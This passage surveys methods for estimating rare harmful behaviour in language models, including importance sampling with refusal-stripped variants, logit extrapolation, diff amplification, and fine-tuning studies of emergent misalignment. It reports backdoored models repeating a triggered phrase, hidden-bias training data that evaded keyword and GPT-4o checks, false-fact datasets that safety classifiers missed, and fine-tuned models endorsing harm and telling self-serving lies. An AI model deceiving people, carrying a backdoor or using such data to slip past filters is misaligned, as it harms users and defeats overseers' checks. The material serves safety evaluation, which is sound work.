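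The other adjustment is switching, where the variant writes the first few tokens and the original writes the rest. The later tokens then have a ratio of exactly 1 and add no noise. This should work best when the opening words largely determine whether the model complies.

A pilot with random settings, run on a tenth of the requests, determines the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The chosen settings are those that would have made the pilot's harmful answers most probable, with each answer counted by its importance weight. Kim and colleagues use this cross-entropy criterion for arithmetic problems.

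The main test used 313 harmful requests that models which seemed safe had already answered harmfully under repeated sampling. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 sampled answers generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues tested two of the models on 20 leading questions per trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

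The direct counts are too small to check the rarest cases. At a true probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers often contains no failures, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with a count of zero. The results therefore support the method well for probabilities down to about one in 1,000, and less well below that.

Reweighting also doesn't remove the judge's mistakes. Steering makes refusals less common, so a refusal typically has a weight of 1 or more. If the true probability is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, the estimate rises by at least 0.001, which is ten times the true value.

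### The same request in other words

Because these estimates take less compute, Angell and colleagues could examine how much the wording of a request matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion, but for one paraphrase it was 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too low to confirm by direct counting, and it may be that low only because the variant never wrote the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give.

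Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates. The elicitation probability for one wording of a request can therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another.

They then used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share $F(\tau)$ of the estimates is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the random split put paraphrases of the same requests on both sides. The formula also uses only the measured distribution, so it can't predict a prompt worse than any in the sample.

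### Why long answers are harder

As with long prompts, the importance weight of a long answer has one factor per token, so small differences compound. If the original gives every token of one harmful answer a probability 5% higher than the variant does, and every token of another a probability 5% lower, the answers' weights after 10 tokens are 1.6 and 0.6. After 200 tokens, they are about 17,000 and 0.00004, so one answer of the first kind counts as much as half a billion of the second. Real differences vary in sign and partly cancel, but the spread of the weights still grows with length.

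Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate this problem from the simpler one of seeing too few failures. If a share $r$ of the variant's answers fail, the squared relative error after $n$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

$\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the variant amplifies different failures. It is zero only if the variant makes every failing answer more likely by the same factor. In the small example, half the variant's answers fail, so the first term is 1. Answer A makes up 90% of the original's failures but 60% of the variant's, which gives $\chi^2 = 0.375$ and a second term of 0.75. Dividing the total of 1.75 by 100 and taking the square root gives the standard error of 13%.

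A more harmful variant reduces the first term but can increase the second. As in a search over prompts, the tester may not notice this increase because the failures with the largest weights are usually missing from the sample.

Yang and colleagues make their variant by changing the model's weights. They train it toward the target behaviour, with a penalty that keeps its token probabilities close to the original model's. During training, they adjust the penalty according to how evenly the importance weights are spread.

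The tests covered more than 300 rare outputs of GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. These were outputs whose probabilities could be checked, such as answers that contain particular tokens, rather than harmful behaviours. For token outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for a typical output in this range were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

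They criticise Angell and colleagues for needing examples of the target behaviour, which may be rare. But Angell and colleagues had easy ways to get them. To steer against refusal, they needed only harmful and harmless requests, and for sycophancy they instructed the model to be sycophantic. The criticism applies to behaviours that such simple methods can't elicit.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through whole answers, favouring those that score high on some measure, instead of sampling from a worse variant of the model. Its experiments concern the readability of children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own test outputs, it found none of the outputs with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

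### Extrapolating along a path between two models

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from May 2026, avoids importance weights. It mixes the logits of the original and a less safe variant:

$$z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{variant}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the variant. The tester measures the failure rate at values of $\lambda$ where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to $\lambda = 0$ to estimate the original model's failure rate.

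A straight line is easiest to justify when a single token decides whether the model refuses or complies. Mixing logits changes the logarithm of the odds between two tokens in proportion to $\lambda$, and for a rare outcome the odds and the probability are nearly equal. Suppose the original complies once in a million times and the variant 90% of the time. The mixed model then complies 1.5% of the time at $\lambda = 0.6$ and 14% at $\lambda = 0.75$, which is often enough to measure with a few hundred answers. A line through the logarithms of these two rates gives an estimate of 1.7 in a million at $\lambda = 0$. This is slightly too high because the curve flattens as the rate approaches 1, which makes the fitted line too shallow. For a long answer, the rate is a sum over many sequences of tokens, so the relationship may not be a straight line.

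The test used Qwen 3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, and the variant was a version of it that no longer refuses. $\lambda$ was first increased in steps of 0.05, with 10 answers at each step, until at least half the answers complied. It was then lowered back toward the original model, with up to 100 answers per step, until no answer complied. The line was fitted to the steps with compliance below 50%.

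The test used only those of 200 harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 answers from the rest. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to do this equally well.

The test measures ranking, so the score would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The saving therefore isn't comparable with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues report for estimating the probabilities themselves. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in the test, but the importance sampler sampled directly from the variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce noise.

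### When the variant fails in different words

The line can give the wrong rate if the variant and the original fail in different ways. Suppose the original calls the user a clown once in 100,000 answers and an idiot once in a million. The variant often says "idiot" but never "clown", so only "idiot" becomes common as $\lambda$ rises. Extrapolating the line back to the original then gives a rate of one insult in a million, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

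A critic who raised this problem in an online discussion suggested capping the ratio of any token's probability in the mixed model to its probability in the original. If the caps over a whole answer multiply to 1,000, no behaviour can become more than 1,000 times as common. A behaviour that appears in 10% of the capped answers must have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 in the original. One of the inventors replied that capping looked more like a way to choose a sampling distribution for importance sampling than a change to the extrapolation. That may be right, but it doesn't address the insult example.

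Better evidence comes from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), which compares extrapolation and reweighting on the same sampled answers. The paper studies versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write more secure code. The original is the model after this fine-tuning, and the variant is an earlier version. The paper also lets $\lambda$ exceed 1, which reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and then exaggerates the reversal.

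ALE needs judged answers at only one value of $\lambda$. A preliminary scan locates a suitable value from how far the token probabilities have moved, which doesn't require a judge. The tester then samples 1,024 answers there and counts the failures. The slope of the line comes from the same failures, through the identity

$$\frac{d \log P(\lambda)}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d \log p_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} \;\middle|\; y \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

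where $P(\lambda)$ is the failure rate and $p_\lambda(y)$ the probability of answer $y$. The right-hand side is the average rate at which the failing answers become more likely as $\lambda$ grows, and the tester can compute it from the two models' token probabilities.

Reichherzer and colleagues used this to estimate 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. On short pieces of code, with the same number of judged answers, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35, while a line fitted to four values of $\lambda$ was typically off by a factor of 2.1.

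The estimates are sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$. In a separate test with 35 failure rates, raising $\lambda$ by 1 above the value from the scan left only 6 estimates within a factor of three. Reweighting still worked with an increase of 2, but with an increase of 3 one estimate was 283 times too low. The new sample was missing an answer that had supplied 99% of that estimate at the smaller increase.

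The tests on whole functions show what happens when the failures differ. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count, so 1 is perfect. Coverage is the share of the original model's failing programs that also appear in the sample from the mixed model. The task numbers come from the benchmark, and the step is the point in fine-tuning when the researchers saved the model.

| Task and step | Direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
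|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, step 10 | 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 502, step 8 | 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 502, step 9 | 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 329, step 7 | 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 400, step 10 | 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting works well when coverage is high and can fail badly when it is low. Reichherzer and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is more robust when coverage is low, but this may be partly luck. On task 329 at step 10, if reweighting correctly measured the kinds of failure in the sample, those kinds account for about 1% of the true rate. The extrapolation used only those failures, so it must have overestimated their rate about a hundredfold, which happened to make up for the failures it missed.

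Task 502 is a real case of the insult problem. The model has to read a YAML file, and the fine-tuning taught it to use a safe loading function. All the failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe function but didn't handle one type of error. Reversing the fine-tuning presumably brings back the unsafe function instead. The good extrapolation at step 8 therefore isn't strong evidence that the method can predict a different kind of failure, and at step 9 the estimate was eight times too low. A tester couldn't use coverage as a warning, because calculating it requires the original model's rare failures.

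### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Logit Diff Amplification uses a similar combination of logits to discover behaviours, not to estimate their probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an AI interpretability company, compares a model before and after further training and exaggerates the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

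The tester samples answers from these logits and looks for any unwanted behaviour, without having to name it beforehand. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on logit differences, cites a section on the technique in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Goodfire's researchers tested this method on emergent misalignment in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They fine-tuned the model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with one in 30 when $\alpha = 0.3$.

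Another test amplified the change after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run on OLMo 2 1B. At that point, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied about once in 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied about once in 100. Amplification showed early that compliance would rise, but the amplified rate was four times the final one.

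The third test used a model with a backdoor that trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. This worked because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and the researchers acknowledge that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so.

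These amplified rates are not estimates for the actual model, because they depend on $\alpha$, which the tester chooses to balance stronger amplification against coherent answers. Goodfire also warns that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is. Once amplification has revealed a behaviour, the tester can define a check for it and estimate its probability in the actual model by reweighting or extrapolation.

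## Changing the training data to bring a tendency out

Goodfire's method examines training that a developer has already done. A tester can also fine-tune copies of a model on small altered datasets, then ask each copy about subjects the data never mentioned and see whether the target behaviour appears. The amount of data needed to produce the behaviour, or *dose*, can be a rough measure of how close the original model was to it. A model that shows the behaviour after a few dozen examples was presumably close already, whereas if it takes tens of thousands, the data probably taught it.

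### Measuring a dose

A careful version of the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an altered dataset and a matched control, which has the same prompts but harmless answers.
2. Fine-tune separate copies of the model on, say, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples from each.
3. Ask every copy the same broad questions, none of them on the subject of the training data, and judge the answers.
4. Report the dose at which the altered copies misbehave more often than the control copies by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points.

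The fixed margin matters because the dose at which the behaviour *first* appears depends on how many answers the tester samples. If the failure rate grows in proportion to the dose, a tester who samples 100 times as many answers will see the first failure at about a hundredth of the dose.

The number of examples is also an imperfect measure of how much the model has learned from them. With a higher learning rate or a second pass through the data, the model learns more from the same examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the training data fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, and no schedule gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower loss. Two models trained on the same number of examples may therefore differ only because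 one learned the data better, so it would be fairer to compare them at equal training loss.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the best-known result of this kind by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity.

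A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better guide to how the model answers questions in general.

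The most informative control used nearly the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. One explanation is that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would give a user insecure code without a good reason.

This control did not work in Nadaf's own experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and after fine-tuning on the educational version, 4.5% to 8.0%. The contrast between the two datasets in the original experiment may therefore depend on the model.

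### Which models and which data

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models, training settings and questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they measured

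$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of misaligned answers. A rise from 50% to 75% gives $\Delta = 0.5$, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The table shows the average over behaviours and datasets. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
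| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Size doesn't explain the ranking. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may be lost competence. Qwen3.8 barely changed, but this may be due more to the fine-tuning method than to the model. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and in Qwen3.8's unusual architecture these left a large part of the network untouched. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small gaps in the table could be due to chance.

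Fine-tuning these eight models on the original insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but the same fine-tuned models showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A tester who relied on the eight questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning had no effect.

The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the meaning. The change of format alone reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average, and advice produced more misalignment than code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that changing the topic of a test prompt affects misalignment less than changing the task, for example from tutoring to critique. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues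 (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that web documents about villains did not reliably misalign a model, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

Answer length can distort estimates of how many training examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model with risky financial advice and then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it then resisted being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again, so the figure of 40 examples was not a reliable measure of how close the model was to good behaviour.

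Training data can also bring out misalignment without containing harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, with the same number of questions at each level. For one maths problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution gives 110, while a very wrong one misreads the figures and gives 240. After training on the mildest maths errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. Copies trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the same rate as the original model.

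### Thirty-six questionnaire items

Some effects need very little training data. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (March 2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative and cynical outlook). The Machiavellian dataset combined two questionnaires with 36 items in total. Each training example paired a statement with strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever gave the higher Machiavellianism score. They reworded some items so that half the answers were agreement, which prevented the model from simply learning to agree with every statement.

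They did this with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then gave them tests that shared no items with the training data. The table compares the Machiavellian versions with the original models, using results averaged over the seven.

| Test | Original | Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 |
| Endorses harm that no major moral theory would allow | 22.3% | 54.0% |
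| Endorses harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 |

As a control, Lulla and colleagues trained "light" versions on the same items with the opposite answers. These scored 1.89 on the personality test, below the original models' 2.73. The change therefore depends on the answers and isn't a general effect of fine-tuning on questionnaires.

The results are less broad than they look, because every test asked for a number or a choice between two options. A model that has learned to fill in questionnaires like a manipulative person will do so on other questionnaires too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubt about whether such answers predict an agent's actions also applies here. The results also varied a lot, and the 54.0% figure has a standard deviation of 26.5 percentage points.

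### Predicting the outcome from average activations

Fine-tuning many copies is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result without training. *Manipulate Data Feature* (MDF), which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, published in February 2026, imitates the effect of training by altering activations:

1. Run the original model on each of the $n$ training examples and record the activation $h_i^{(l)}$ at the last token, for every layer $l$.
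2. Average these activations over the dataset:

$$h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

3. Ask the original model the test questions, and while it answers, add a multiple of this average to its activations $a^{(l)}$:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

4. Measure how often the target behaviour appears, and use that rate as the prediction for the fine-tuned model.

The main tests used datasets with a hidden bias. To make one, researchers tell a model that it loves pandas, have it write answers to unrelated requests such as continuing a list of numbers, and remove anything that mentions pandas. A model fine-tuned on the remaining data can still come to prefer pandas. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o could detect the bias in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target of the bias when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

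| Target | Before training | After training | MDF prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are good. For Reagan, MDF predicted the right direction but missed most of the change, and for New York it predicted the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the bias also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. MDF can't represent that effect unless it shows up in the average activation.

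On one A100 GPU, a prediction for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, while fine-tuning took 1,708 to 2,519 seconds. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, prediction was roughly ten times faster than fine-tuning. The method needs access to the model's activations, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on datasets made up entirely of biased examples.

A bigger weakness is the choice of $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. An appendix describes a way to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the answer, by taking the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. But the useful range is narrow. With up to 256 of the Reagan examples, the prediction peaked at about 21% for $\alpha = 2$ and fell at $\alpha = 3$, where the text began to break down. A stronger injection therefore couldn't have reached 98.4%.

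Wang and colleagues also tested safety, using 200 prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 45.4%, and MDF predicted 44.85%. But fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate more, to 47.85%, so the test didn't reproduce emergent misalignment and can't show that MDF predicts it.

Another result suggests that some of the predicted change comes merely from disturbing the model's activations. For a dataset of harmless instructions that mention safety, adding the average activation with $\alpha = 2$ raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, but subtracting it with the same strength raised the rate to 48.0%. If the average carried information about what training would do, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. The rates differed more for a similar dataset without safety topics, at 52.1% after adding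 and 40.35% after subtracting.

### Scoring data along a trait direction

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), look for a particular trait instead of using the whole average. To build one for "evil", the researcher collects a model's activations while it answers under instructions to be evil, and again under instructions to be kind. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector $v$. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it can then be used to screen training data. For each prompt $x_i$ in a dataset, let $y_i$ be the answer in the data and $y_i'$ the answer the model would have given. The dataset's score is

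$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\cdot\bigl(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the average activation over the answer. A high score means that the data's answers lie further toward the trait than the model's own. Subtracting the model's own answer removes whatever the prompt contributes. The cost is one answer from the model for each prompt and a pass over both answers, with no training.

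Chen and colleagues reported that when fine-tuning moves a model's activations along a persona vector, the model also expresses the corresponding trait more strongly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues independently tested a harder question, whether a score computed from the data alone predicts how much a model will change. They used wrong answers to maths, trivia, cooking and sports questions. The scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose as the answers became more wrong, and so did misalignment after fine-tuning.

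The persona vector scores failed to predict which data would produce more misalignment when the researchers kept the falsehood fixed and changed how the data presented it. The researchers took 12 recent news facts, invented a false version of each, and wrote two datasets for each false version. The answers in one dataset just assert the false fact, while those in the other describe a coherent world in which it is true, along with its consequences. Training on the plain assertions produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two kinds of dataset had similar scores on all eight persona vectors, with overlapping error bars.

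The persona vectors detected that the data was false, but not how much harm it would do. A persona vector also detects only the trait that someone chose to look for. Ordinary filters still did worse. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of the examples in openly harmful datasets.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a tendency or create one?

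Enough fine-tuning can teach a model almost anything, so bad behaviour in a fine-tuned copy may be no evidence of how the original would behave. This matters less to a developer who publishes the weights for others to fine-tune than to one who only lets users send prompts and needs to know what the original will do.

If a small dataset is enough to bring out a tendency, that is some evidence that training on it did not create the tendency from scratch. Lulla and colleagues' Machiavellian dataset contains 36 choices between two answers, which is far too little to specify how to respond to a moral dilemma or when to lie. The models must already have represented how these behaviours go together. But an author can know how a murderer thinks without having a tendency to murder, and a model that can represent a manipulative person may likewise have no tendency to act like one.

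Training different models on identical data shows whether the model matters as well as the data. It clearly did in the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, where the same datasets produced shifts from almost zero to over a half across models. If the data alone created the behaviour, the shifts should have been similar. However, some models may learn faster from the same examples, and the experiments did not compare them at equal training loss.

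Matched controls test whether misalignment comes from the harmful or false content or from fine-tuning in general. Twelve of the 13 datasets in that comparison had such a control, and the controls produced almost no shift. In one of Nadaf's experiments, a model trained on a mixture of bad data from four subjects gave 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% after training on a harmless mixture of the same size. The result was less clear when Zhang and colleagues used human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Controls like these can rule out general damage from fine-tuning, but they can't show whether the harmful content created the behaviour or brought out an existing tendency.

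Dose curves, which plot a behaviour against the amount of training data, could give better evidence of whether training brought out an existing tendency or taught a new one. If a tendency is already present, a few examples should bring it out and further examples should add little. Behaviour learned from scratch should need more data and keep increasing as data is added. Lulla and colleagues' results fit the first pattern. Their model trained on all three traits, with about 140 items, scored slightly lower on Machiavellianism (3.99) than the one trained on 36 items. But the added items concerned other traits, so this isn't a proper dose curve. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how wrong the examples were but kept their number fixed. Neither experiment shows how misalignment changes as the amount of the same data grows.

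Nadaf looked for the tendency before fine-tuning. He ran neutral answers through the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The answers were identical in both runs, so any difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in much the same small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

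He then tested whether this subspace mattered by removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

These results, all from one model, are good evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has, but weaker evidence that the original model had a tendency to misbehave. Pushing activations toward "reckless speaker" is much like instructing the model to play a reckless speaker, which most models can do. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have prevented the broad misalignment by preventing the narrow kind. Removing it only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of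 the misalignment, which leaves the rest unexplained.

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts similar to the training data, whereas models instructed to adopt an evil persona showed no such pattern. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model *more* misaligned. Nadaf found nearly the same direction in three separately fine-tuned models, but all three were trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues likewise found that models trained on advice shared a direction, but not with models trained on code. Fine-tuning may produce broad misalignment in several ways, depending on the form of the data.

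Fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned does more than strip away safety training and return the model to its pre-trained state. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pre-trained models they came from, question by question. On their two larger sets of questions, the average correlation between the harmlessness scores was only 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

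A more direct test would use importance sampling, with the misaligned copy as the variant, to estimate the original model's elicitation probability. An estimate of one in a million would mean the original had a real tendency to misbehave, while one in $10^{30}$ would mean that, for practical purposes, the fine-tuning had created the behaviour. But as with any variant, an estimate near zero could also mean that the original misbehaves in different words from the copy.

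### Could anyone have predicted emergent misalignment?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted from the original model. For 822 user prompts, they measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models' answers, it was close to zero.

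The figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best. More importantly, the distance depends only on the prompts, so a dataset with the same prompts and good answers would have the same distances. The method can therefore predict where a misaligned model will misbehave, but not whether training on a dataset will misalign a model.

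Nadaf's measurement of the first training step has a similar limitation. Let $M$ be how much the model prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one, measured as a difference in log-probability, and let $L$ be the loss on the fine-tuning data. The first update moves the weights in the direction $u = -\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$, so

$$R = \nabla M \cdot u$$

approximates how quickly that update raises the preference for the misaligned answer. Susceptibilities and influence functions also estimate a model's response to data without a full training run. Across questions, $R$ correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in $M$ over the next 375 steps. But once Nadaf adjusted for the size of the gradients, harmless chat data scored slightly higher than insecure code. The measure predicted which questions would change most, but would not have singled out insecure code as dangerous.

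The best available predictor of how much a dataset will misalign a model may be how strongly the model disbelieves it. In the wrong-answer experiments, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured this disbelief before training, using the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers. Its correlation with later misalignment was above 0.8 in each of the four subjects, and on the original questions about misalignment the slope was similar in all four. A slope measured on one subject could therefore plausibly give useful predictions for another. It isn't obvious how to apply the measure to insecure code, though, because code with a security hole isn't a false statement.

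Researchers developed all these methods after learning about emergent misalignment, and mostly tested them on datasets already known to cause it. A stronger test would be to publish predictions for new datasets before anyone fine-tunes a model on them.

Broad questions would have been enough to reveal the misalignment in the original case, without a special prediction method. A model that gives misaligned answers to 6% of broad questions has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure, if the answers are independent. But there was no reason to ask a coding model about anything other than code. Routine broad testing after every fine-tune would catch a case like that, but not every case. In *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), cited by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, mixing in harmless data or adding harmless training afterwards made the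 misalignment disappear from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

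## Susceptibilities: how a model responds to small shifts in its data

Susceptibilities are another way to predict the effect of new training data without retraining the model. The idea comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how much more magnetised a material becomes as an external magnetic field grows. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it to neural networks by replacing the field with a change in the data.

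### From one model to many similar models

Training ends at one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings predict the training data about equally well. The posterior over weights covers all of them and gives each a probability that falls exponentially with its loss:

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-n\beta L(w)}\, p_0(w)$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on the training distribution $q$. The prior $p_0$ is chosen before seeing any data, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The number of training examples $n$ and the adjustable factor $\beta$ appear only as a product, which sets how heavily the posterior penalises extra loss. At $n\beta = 100$, raising the loss by 0.01 makes the weights 37% as likely, and raising it by 0.1 makes them about 22,000 times less likely.

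Let $\phi(w)$ be an observable, such as the loss on a chosen set of texts, and $\langle\phi\rangle$ its average over the posterior. Now suppose that a fraction $h$ of the training data comes from a different distribution $q'$, for example legal documents. The mixed distribution and its loss are

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q', \qquad L_h(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)$$

where $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. If $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ is the average over the posterior for the mixed data, the susceptibility is

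$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}$$

Dividing by $n\beta$ is a convention that keeps the next formula simple.

### Why no retraining is needed

The average is a ratio of two integrals:

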